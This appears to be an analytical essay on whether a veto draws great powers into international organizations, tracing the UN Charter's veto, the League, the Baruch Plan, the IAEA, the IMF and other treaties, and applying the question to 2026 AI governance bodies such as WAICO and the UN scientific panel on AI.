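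Opponents of the veto lost a possible leader when France changed sides. Before the conference, France had signalled that it would decline a permanent seat. Its leaders then concluded that other powers would have a veto whatever France did, and a French diplomat advised Paris that with a veto, France could keep the Council from "meddling unduly in affairs which are our own".

The United States also found other powers' vetoes less welcome than its own. According to State Department minutes, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of state during the Manchurian crisis, wanted the United States to be free to act in the Americas without facing a Security Council veto, even if the Soviet Union objected. Article 51 of the Charter met much of this concern by letting states defend themselves, alone or together, until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

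On 22 May the smaller states sent the sponsoring powers (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) a list of 23 questions about the voting rule. The questions exposed a disagreement among the powers. On 1 June Molotov announced that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute, although the Americans had been telling everyone the opposite.

Truman had already sent Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, to Moscow to talk about Poland, and Hopkins raised the problem with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin asked Molotov what it was about, called it "an insignificant matter" and accepted the American view. Stettinius believed there would have been no UN if Stalin had backed Molotov.

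### The statement of 7 June and the vote

In their reply of 7 June, the sponsoring powers kept discussion free of the veto but conceded little else. They held that if the Council had to decide whether a question was procedural, that decision was itself subject to veto. A permanent member could therefore block a ruling that a question was procedural and so keep its power to veto the question itself.

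The reply also cited the League to argue that the permanent members were not acquiring a new right, since permanent members of the League Council had always been able to block a decision. The change was that a non-permanent member would no longer be able to block one on its own. Minutes in the State Department records show that the drafters reworded the passage on League voting to make it more accurate, and that China asked for the sentence stating that non-permanent members "individually would have no 'veto'". The reply added that the great powers could not be expected to accept a duty to act on a decision they had not agreed to.

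This reading of the League had some support outside the conference. *The Veto* (1945), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, held that unanimity had paralysed the League but that a simple majority rule was unworkable. On that view, a veto for five states was a compromise between the two.

Evatt did not accept it. The Australian amendment would have kept the veto for enforcement but removed it from the peaceful settlement of disputes. Holding up a copy of the draft Charter, Connally told the veto's critics that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say, "We tore up the charter!" He then ripped up the copy and threw the pieces on the table.

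The committee rejected the Australian amendment by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. More delegations supported it or abstained than voted against it. The committee approved the Yalta formula by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba opposed and again 15 abstentions.

### Whether other rules were available

James argues that much about the veto could have turned out differently. France nearly refused a veto. Roosevelt wanted the powers to consider Brazil for a sixth permanent seat. The number became five because Britain pressed for France and the United States pressed for China, each for its own strategic reasons. The rule on abstention changed several times, and the freedom to discuss was in doubt until the last weeks.

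But James thinks the UN could not have existed without at least three vetoes, for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The "evitable" in the article's title refers to how many states got a veto, which ones and over what.

The conference gives some reason to doubt the great powers' threats. The Soviet delegation had treated a veto over discussion as essential a week before Stalin dismissed the issue as unimportant. Campbell believes that after Yalta American leaders thought abandoning the UN would be too damaging politically, so Connally could not easily have carried out his threat. A united group of small states might have won Evatt's amendment. It is much harder to imagine them winning a rule that let the Council send American or Soviet troops to war over their governments' objections, and Evatt did not ask for one.

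### Where the Charter requires the five powers' consent

The Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members for three main things: everyday decisions (Article 27), amendments (Article 108) and the start of the organization (Article 110).

| | UN Charter, 1945 | League of Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive decisions | Seven of the eleven Council members, including the five (Article 27) | Normally every member present |
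| Amendments | Two-thirds of the General Assembly, then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including the five (Article 108) | Ratification by every Council member and a majority of the Assembly's members |
| Entry into force | Ratification by the five and a majority of the other signatories (Article 110) | Ratification by Germany and any three of the five principal Allied powers |

Article 108 of the UN Charter makes the rest of the bargain permanent, since no one can remove a permanent member's veto unless that member ratifies the change. A New Zealand delegate later complained that the five permanent members had insisted on this against widespread opposition and had brought the UN into the world "with its hands manacled and its feet fettered" (Papers Past). The League's Covenant was even harder to amend on paper, but a Charter amendment binds every member once enough have ratified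 it, which a Covenant amendment did not.

Article 110 of the Charter did the most to prevent a repetition of 1920, when the League opened without its main sponsor, the United States. Under this article, the UN could not exist without the Senate's approval, and every other government knew this when senators voted in July 1945.

The same condition let the Soviet Union, Britain, France or China keep the Charter from taking effect by delaying ratification. The powers accepted that risk for a few months to be certain that all five would be members from the start. An entry-into-force condition could have guaranteed American membership on the first day without Article 27, under any voting rule the Senate would accept, but it could not keep the United States in afterwards or make it take part.

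### The Senate's approval

The Foreign Relations Committee held short hearings on the Charter in July 1945, and the Senate approved it on July 28 by 89 votes to 2. In 1919, the same committee, under Lodge, had held hearings for six weeks.

The veto reassured senators who cared most about sovereignty. Vandenberg, a Republican whose support Truman needed, was "thrilled" that it was "so conservative from a nationalist standpoint". Connally had argued in San Francisco that the United States should keep the right to say no because it would have to supply most of the resources and manpower. The veto may not fully explain the Senate's approval of the Charter, since the war had changed much else since 1920.

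The veto did not settle who in Washington would control American troops. Article 43 of the Charter expected members to make separate agreements to supply forces to the Security Council. Senators asked whether the president would need a new treaty for these agreements, which would require two-thirds of the Senate, or only a majority in both houses. Truman replied in a message from the Potsdam conference that he would ask Congress for legislation approving them. The Congressional Record (1945) prints the message under the date of the final vote. Borah had warned in 1919 that one delegate's vote in Geneva could take the decision for war away from Congress. Giving the president's delegate a veto would not have met that objection, but Truman's promise to bring the agreements to Congress partly did.

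Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., a grandson of Wilson's opponent who had also represented Massachusetts in the Senate, thought his grandfather would have approved this treaty, partly because of the veto.

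## Whether a veto brings great powers into an organization

The United States could have had a veto in the League, as it does in the United Nations, but it joined only the United Nations. In March 1920 the Senate voted 49–35 for the League, seven votes short of the two-thirds needed. In July 1945 it voted 89–2 for the UN Charter. James's *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* quotes the League historian Frank Walters, who wrote that the League's veto was "in part intended to forestall opposition in the American Senate". If Walters was right, Wilson and his colleagues had already tried to bring in the United States by giving it a veto, and it hadn't worked.

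### What changed between 1920 and 1945

| | League, 1919–1920 | United Nations, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| American veto | Yes, shared with every member at the meeting | Yes, shared with four other states |
| Standing guarantee of territory | Yes, in Article 10 | No |
| Link to a peace treaty | The Covenant was part of the Treaty of Versailles | None |
| Senators on the delegation | None | Connally and Vandenberg |
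| Control of the Senate | The president's opponents, by 49 seats to 47 | The president's party, with 57 of 96 seats |
| Public opinion | Wide support for some kind of league, division over its terms | Large majorities in polls for joining |
| Experience of war | One world war, over for 16 months by the last vote | A second world war, still going on against Japan |
| Final vote | 49–35 | 89–2 |

The treaty fell only seven votes short in 1920, and almost any of these differences might have supplied them. With 57 Democrats in the Senate, for example, a president who kept his party together would have needed seven Republicans instead of 17. Even without these changes, Wilson could probably have won the vote by telling Democrats to accept the reservations.

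The near-unanimity of 1945 is harder to explain, because it required a change of mind in both parties. Most of this change seems to have come before the veto. The Senate passed the Connally Resolution of 1943, which specified no voting rule, by 85–5, already close to the result of July 1945. Senators risked less by voting for a resolution than for a treaty, and they knew they would see the details later, but they were no longer arguing about whether to join. Wertheim dates the decisive shift among officials and foreign policy experts to 1940–1942, and thinks the later conferences mostly refined a plan that already existed.

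The UN Charter dropped the League's guarantee of members' territory, which had been the main objection to joining the League in 1919. This also made the veto more valuable, because it left no standing pledge that a veto could not block. The veto may have reassured senators in 1945 only because the guarantee was gone.

The other differences also helped the Charter. Senators who disliked the Treaty of Versailles's Shantung terms had a reason to vote against the League, but the Charter contained no peace terms. Wilson had taken less influential Republicans to Paris, as James notes, whereas Connally and Vandenberg went home to defend a text they had helped negotiate. Of the irreconcilables of 1919, Borah was dead, and Hiram Johnson of California, who opposed the Charter in committee, was too ill to vote.

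Two votes can't show how much each of these changes mattered, because they all happened together. This was partly deliberate, as Roosevelt's planners had studied the defeat of 1920 and tried to avoid every cause of it at once. Nobody asked the Senate to approve a Charter without a veto, so the claims by Truman and Hull that it would have refused remain predictions. Later organizations offer better tests, since some gave great powers no veto and others offered them one that they declined.

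### Baruch's plan to punish violators without a veto

The UN's founders designed the veto before anyone had used an atomic bomb. Less than a year after the Charter was signed, the United States proposed giving up part of the veto.

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

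Most of Baruch's plan came from the State Department's earlier Acheson–Lilienthal report. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, that report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch's one major addition was punishment that no Security Council member could veto.

In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch argued that people would not trust a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, since earlier promises to renounce weapons had failed. Violators had to face quick and certain punishment. Under the Charter, however, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so a permanent member that broke the treaty could block its own punishment. There would also be little time for debate, since Baruch estimated that a state which seized one of the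 authority's plants could build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He added that he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy.

### Gromyko's reply

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, now the Soviet delegate to the commission, proposed instead that governments first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and only then work out how to enforce it. He also rejected any change to the veto.

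Gromyko set out his objections on 14 February 1947, in a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He agreed that violators should be punished and said he had heard nobody argue otherwise. The dispute was over whether the Security Council would punish them under the Charter or in breach of it. He argued that setting aside great-power unanimity would mean assuming from the start that the great powers were the most likely violators, and would spread suspicion among them. He called the claim that unanimity might prevent punishment "absolutely groundless".

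He was more flexible about everyday control. He said the inspection body could decide by majority "in appropriate cases", as long as sanctions stayed with the Security Council. Molotov had accepted the same division a few months earlier.

Gromyko was right that the Baruch Plan treated great powers as suspects, though it could hardly avoid doing so, since they were the states most able to build a bomb. But his claim that unanimity would not obstruct punishment was true only if no permanent member broke the treaty, and Baruch worried that one would.

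Baruch's argument also had a gap. A majority vote could authorize punishing the Soviet Union, but it could not supply the armies to do so, and the result would have been a war between great powers. Other states also had some recourse if a great power used its veto. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the commission's own findings recognized that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence. Abolishing the veto would have made it easier to punish a great power lawfully, and perhaps to win other governments' support, but the punishment would have been almost as dangerous.

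### Why the Soviet refusal is a poor test of the veto

The commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Netherlands had suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, which would have shown how much support the rest of the plan had, but did not press the idea. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

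The United States proposed a body without a veto and the Soviet Union stayed out, which at first sight is strong evidence for the League argument. Kihss described the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement, but the cable *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946) lists the loss of that veto as one of Gromyko's three main objections. The other two were that the plan did not put atomic control under the Security Council and did not ban the weapons first. In February Gromyko spent much of his speech on the ban.

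A veto would probably not have satisfied the Soviet government. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Gromyko, forty years later, felt sure Stalin would never have abandoned work on a Soviet bomb. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Under the Baruch Plan, foreign managers would have run Soviet atomic plants whether or not the Soviet Union could veto punishment.

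The American position was hardly more flexible. Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes a growing belief among prominent officials that the United States could and should keep its nuclear monopoly. Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need another one or two decades to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. French, Dutch and Australian delegates had tried to move the talks to technical questions, where agreement looked easier, but the Americans kept returning to the veto.

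The Soviet Union objected strongly to losing its veto over punishment under the Baruch Plan, but this does not show that it would have accepted the same plan with a veto.

### The atomic agency that both superpowers joined

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much less ambitious body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and check that states did not use its help to make weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined when it began work in 1957, and neither has a veto.

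The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency makes most decisions by simple majority and needs two-thirds for a few matters, such as the budget. Each governor has one vote. The superpowers got reserved seats instead of a veto. The agency's founding statute required the outgoing Board to designate the five members most advanced in atomic technology for seats on the next Board, which in 1957 meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.

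Choosing the rest of the Board was harder. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, describes how twelve governments, including the American and Soviet ones, worked out a formula for 23 members. Israel said no major international organization used "so tortuous a method" to select its governing body. India's delegate warned that control by a few industrial countries would create a colonial situation in the atomic age. According to a declassified American report in the National Security Archive, the two superpowers nevertheless firmly opposed any change to the Board's composition at the 1956 conference that approved the statute, though they were "in effect cooperating to advance opposing political interests".

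The great powers could do without a veto in the International Atomic Energy Agency because it had little power over them. Its safeguards applied to projects that it assisted or that governments placed under its supervision. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, expected that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada would probably not ask for assistance in the foreseeable future. Their weapons factories were therefore outside the system. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but the five recognized nuclear powers did not.

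The great powers kept their vetoes over punishment when they joined the IAEA. If the agency's Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, it reports the state to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block sanctions. Gromyko had offered this same division in 1946, with majority voting on inspection and a veto over sanctions, so in that respect the IAEA is closer to his position than to Baruch's.

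The absence of a veto still worried some Americans. When the Senate approved the statute in 1957, it added that the United States would leave the agency if members adopted an amendment the Senate had refused. In 1982 the American delegation walked out after the agency's General Conference rejected Israel's credentials, and the United States suspended its participation for several months, then returned without a veto. China joined in 1984, and members amended the statute to make room for it among the designated states. The change took effect in 1990.

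### The American share of votes in the monetary fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills, weights its members' votes by their financial contributions. The United States had more than a quarter of the votes when the fund was set up. Changing the fund's rules or the members' contributions required 80 per cent, so the United States had a blocking minority, meaning enough votes to stop either change on its own.

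As the American share fell, members agreed to raise the threshold to 85 per cent, and the change took effect in 1978. The United States now has about 16.5 per cent and can still block these decisions alone. It cannot block an ordinary loan, which needs only a majority of the votes cast.

Congress approved American membership in the International Monetary Fund in July 1945, the same month the Senate voted on the UN Charter. American officials had largely designed the fund, and membership passed both houses as an ordinary law, which didn't require two-thirds of the Senate. The veto therefore may not explain the approval.

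The Soviet Union took part in the International Monetary Fund's founding conference at Bretton Woods in 1944 but never joined. As a member, it would have had roughly 12 per cent of the votes, too few to block anything alone. This may have been one reason it stayed out, but the fund also expected members to report their gold holdings and other economic data, and the Soviet government was exceptionally secretive about them.

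Other great powers have since joined without a blocking share. The People's Republic of China took over China's seat in 1980, and Russia joined in 1992. Both wanted a place in the world economy, and Russia urgently needed loans. States will often accept a weaker vote to get something only members can have.

### Two treaties the United States has not ratified

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to control mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign it, in part because he thought it gave the United States too little say in the Authority's decisions. In 1994, governments tried to address this objection with a new agreement.

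The agreement reserves a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council for the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force in November 1994, so only the United States can ever hold it. Most substantive decisions need the support of two-thirds of the Council's members, and a majority in any one of its four voting groups can block them. The United States would sit in a group of four, so it would need two allies there to block a decision. But the Council can adopt mining regulations and revenue-sharing rules only by consensus, so the United States could block those alone.

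President Bill Clinton sent the convention and the new agreement to the Senate in October 1994. The Foreign Relations Committee recommended them in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate has never voted. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to defeat a treaty if all 100 senators vote. Many of the objections were to obligations that a veto on the Council would not remove, namely the convention's compulsory settlement of disputes and its requirement that coastal states share some revenue from oil and gas found more than 200 nautical miles from shore.

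The United States also lost little by waiting. The Authority opened without it, and American companies could still hope to mine under American law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up the companies' permits to mine in international waters.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gave states a different kind of veto. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors, have ratified it. Any of the 44 can therefore block the treaty for everyone by not ratifying it.

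The drafters wanted to make sure that no state that might be able to build a nuclear weapon stayed out, but the list had the opposite effect on India. India had already said it would not sign, and it objected to a clause that made the treaty depend on India's ratification. It blocked agreement on the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva. Other governments then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it, but India has still not signed.

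The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect every secret test, and they worried that American warheads might not stay reliable without testing. China signed but has not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which left the treaty without ratification from nine of the 44 states it needs to enter into force.

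The UN Charter could not take effect until five named powers ratified it. That requirement worked in 1945 because all five wanted the organization to exist. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar clause naming 44 states, several of which did not want the treaty, and the clause has kept the treaty out of force for three decades. The treaty's preparatory organization has nevertheless built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, with American money and help.

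### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Sorted by whether a power had a veto on offer and whether it joined, the cases look like this:

| | Joined | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Veto on offer | All five permanent members in the UN; the United States in the IMF; Britain, France, Italy and Japan in the League | The United States in the League; the United States in the seabed authority (a veto over some decisions); the United States and China in the test-ban treaty (a veto over its start) |
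| No veto on offer | The United States, the Soviet Union and China in the IAEA; China and Russia in the IMF | The Soviet Union under the Baruch Plan; the Soviet Union in the IMF |

Great powers have joined organizations that gave them no veto and stayed out of others that offered them one, so a veto is neither necessary in general nor sufficient to bring them in.

The number of entries in each box doesn't show that vetoes make no difference, because founders tend to offer a veto when an organization has powers that a great power might fear, and those are the organizations great powers are least willing to join. The IAEA could do without a veto partly because it required so little of the superpowers. If its designers had given it control of American and Soviet weapons plants, they would have faced the same problem Baruch did.

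Whether a veto brings great powers into an organization seems to depend mostly on whether the organization can make new decisions that compel or punish them. The UN had that authority and gave five powers a veto over it, and all five joined. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which withheld the veto. The League is a partial exception, because Britain, France, Italy and Japan joined it without a veto over reports or sanctions in their own disputes. But Japan left after the Assembly condemned it, and Italy left in 1937, after the League imposed sanctions on it over Ethiopia. When an organization can punish its members, a veto may do more to keep a great power in than to persuade it to join.

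The Soviet Union boycotted the Security Council from January 1950 in protest at the Chinese Nationalist government's seat there. Because it was absent, it could not veto the resolutions authorizing the defence of South Korea. It returned in August and used its veto again. No permanent member has ever left the UN, although the veto is only one reason to stay.

How much a power values a veto also depends on how often it expects to be outvoted. James quotes the legal scholar David Caron, who thought that without a veto the United States "would likely need only a few other votes to protect itself". The Soviet Union had one ally among the twelve members of the Atomic Energy Commission, so under majority rule it would have lost almost every serious dispute there with the United States.

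The evidence on inspection is less clear-cut. The IAEA's example suggests that great powers will let a majority run inspections of other countries, but it is little evidence that they would accept the same for themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a harder test. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop it. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined. But no government has ever demanded such an inspection, and US law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. Serious violations go to the Security Council, where the veto applies.

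A veto helps least when a power objects to an obligation in the treaty itself, such as a duty to defend other members' borders, share oil revenue or stop testing warheads. These duties don't come from council votes, so a veto cannot remove them, but reservations or a narrower treaty can. An AI agency could have the same problem if its founding treaty capped the size of training runs, because a state that rejected the cap would gain little from a veto over the agency's later decisions.

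## Why the United States and China are outside AI bodies in 2026

The United States is more isolated than China from international work on AI. China has founded its own AI organization and voted for the UN's scientific panel on AI. The United States voted against the panel, and President Donald Trump has told the UN General Assembly that he rejects any global attempt to control the technology. Neither country signed the two joint statements that other governments published in autumn 2026 asking for more cooperation on frontier AI.

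### The organization China founded

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States did not sign. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026), although António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing.

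Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam also joined within weeks, signing on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members, nearly all in Asia, Africa and Latin America and none in the European Union. The Chinese government counts 38, probably because one country joined after SESEC drew up its list.

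On 6 November, China's legislature approved the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to get the organization running (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November (Kazakov, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). Two of the Security Council's five permanent members have therefore committed themselves to WAICO.

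It is less clear how WAICO will vote. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) found in June, before the signing, that the founders had not specified any decision rules. The agreement has since created a Council, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. SESEC's summary of the agreement does not give the majority that the Council needs, so it leaves open whether China or anyone else has a veto. The full text appears to be public, since SESEC cites a copy on the website Digital Watch.

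A veto would matter little for the work WAICO has taken on so far. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. WAICO also plans to train people in developing countries and match them with suppliers. None of this would require an American company to delay releasing a model or admit an inspector. The United States is outside WAICO by choice, since any state may join.

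### The scientific panel and the September call

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The panel cannot give orders to governments or companies.

The leaders who signed the call of 21 September wanted more than that. Besides asking UN members to explore an international institution, they wanted mandatory testing and independent evaluation of models before release, and they wanted governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

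Counts of the signatories differ. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names, including Finland's president and prime minister and the president of the European Commission, so it represents 20 countries plus the Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries plus the Commission, perhaps by counting Finland twice.

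Stanciuc notes that Britain, France, Japan and India, like the United States and China, had not signed the call. Yet Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement, and France organized the Security Council's meeting on AI two days after the call. A government can leave a call unsigned without opposing the idea, so the missing Chinese signature is weak evidence on its own that China opposes it. The missing American signature is easier to interpret because Trump explained his view the next day.

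Three countries, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, signed both the September call and the WAICO agreement, so they evidently saw no need to choose between them.

### The Paris declaration

France did sign the next statement, the Paris declaration of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists its first signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. Unlike France, the other five governments had also backed the September call. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

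The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promised compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. This requires less of a government than the September call, since national regulators would stay in charge. The United States and China were not among the first signatories, though the declaration remains open to new ones.

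Membership and support at the latest available count look like this:

| Body or statement | United States | China | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains (December 2025) | In | Out | 25 signatories |
| UN vote on the scientific panel (February 2026) | Against | For | 117–2 |
| WAICO (July 2026) | Out | In | 38 countries |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Not signed | Not signed | 20 countries and the European Commission |
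| Paris declaration (November 2026) | Not signed | Not signed | 6 governments, 10 companies, 4 civil society groups |

### Trump's case against global rules

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump flatly refused to accept international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme" (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). He argued that those warning about AI had already been wrong about climate change, which he has long called a hoax. He also refused to "stifle growth" in a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said that whoever masters it first will win.

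Trump's word "globalist" suggests a dislike of outside control much like Lodge's, but he also argues that the danger is exaggerated and that a country which slows down will lose a race. Those would be reasons to reject strict rules even if Americans had written them.

Trump's objection is partly about who would hold power over AI companies, not about government power over them as such. On Truth Social earlier that month, he called the threat to human survival a "hoax" but added that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the administration had used that power against Anthropic by stalling the release of its Mythos model.

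### Washington's own groups and the pressure to choose

The United States has also been building international groups on AI. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with six partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement.

The State Department then drafted a letter urging those 35 countries not to join "duplicative initiatives", according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The draft included the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", but named neither China nor WAICO. As of mid-August, the department had not sent it, so it is stronger evidence of what officials were considering than of what they told other governments.

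Still, the letter and the groups show that the administration will cooperate on AI with partners it has chosen. Its complaint is narrower than Borah's in 1919, since it wants to choose the partners and the purpose.

### China on sovereignty and the United Nations

In a speech reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South". He said that AI development should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and that no single country should monopolize the technology. Guterres similarly said at the same conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI.

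China puts as much weight on sovereignty as on cooperation. In a position paper of 23 July, quoted by ChinaTechNews, it wrote that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and that all have "the right to independently choose their paths" in developing AI. On this view, an international body can help governments with AI but should not tell them how to run it at home.

In their study, Guey, Bougault and their co-authors, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to measure that emphasis by scoring fifteen AI institutions and documents on how much each stresses certain principles. They added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO got +2.0, the UN's panel and dialogue 0, and the European Union's AI Act −2.0. The scores for WAICO are based on statements made before its agreement existed, and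 early statements tend to be broader than finished law. But the ranking fits what Chinese officials say about WAICO's purpose.

Chinese officials also appeal regularly to the United Nations. WAICO's agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, and one of its three priorities is to support the UN's work. Yet China founded WAICO as an independent organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Guey and colleagues compare this to other cases in which states unhappy with existing institutions built competing ones. China can support the UN while competing with Western-led groups. The UN suits China because it has a veto in the Security Council and many friendly governments in the General Assembly.

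The stress on sovereignty suggests one possible reason China did not sign the September call. An institution able to "enable verification" might send foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories and data centres. Other plausible reasons include that the call came mostly from European leaders and that China had founded its own organization two months earlier.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

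Both powers have been more willing to discuss AI with each other. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel between their governments, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest, but without going into a definition. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions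 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That position is broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

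The two governments also did not settle their dispute over computer chips. The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists those controls among the major disputes that remained. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), says there will be an "action plan" for stable relations between the two countries.

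These are promises between two leaders, and a later president could drop them, but they show what each side finds acceptable. An arrangement between two countries requires both to agree, so each has a veto even if no treaty grants one. No other country gets a vote, and neither side has to admit inspectors from a third country.

### Whether a veto would satisfy Washington

A veto might win over a government that resembles the reservationists of 1919, but it would do nothing for one that resembles the irreconcilables.

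On global bodies, the Trump administration looks much more like the irreconcilables. The best evidence is its vote against the scientific panel. The panel cannot bind the United States to anything, so a veto would have given Americans no extra protection. Trump also calls the danger a hoax, so he has little reason to join an organization, even if a veto makes joining less risky.

The talks with Xi are evidence on the other side, because Trump accepted some limits on AI, at least in principle, when they came from a negotiation he controlled. He has also said about AI that "we have to be careful". An administration that wanted no international limits would not have needed to discuss guardrails with China. Perhaps it would consider a small body in which the United States could block every decision, especially if nobody described it as global governance. But the administration has rejected global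 rules in principle without asking for better terms, whereas Lodge's reservationists wrote down the terms they wanted.

If a later administration wanted to join, it would probably value a veto more than American planners needed to in 1945, when they could count on most other members' votes. In February 2026 only Paraguay voted with the United States, and several close American allies signed the September call. Those votes and signatures concerned a panel and a proposal, not binding orders, but they suggest that the United States could easily be outvoted in an AI agency.

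American opposition also now comes from the president rather than the Senate, so senators have no treaty to consider. Offering a veto to reassure them would be premature until a president wants to submit a treaty.

### Americans who want more cooperation

Some of the most prominent people in American AI disagree with Trump. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, called the fears overblown.

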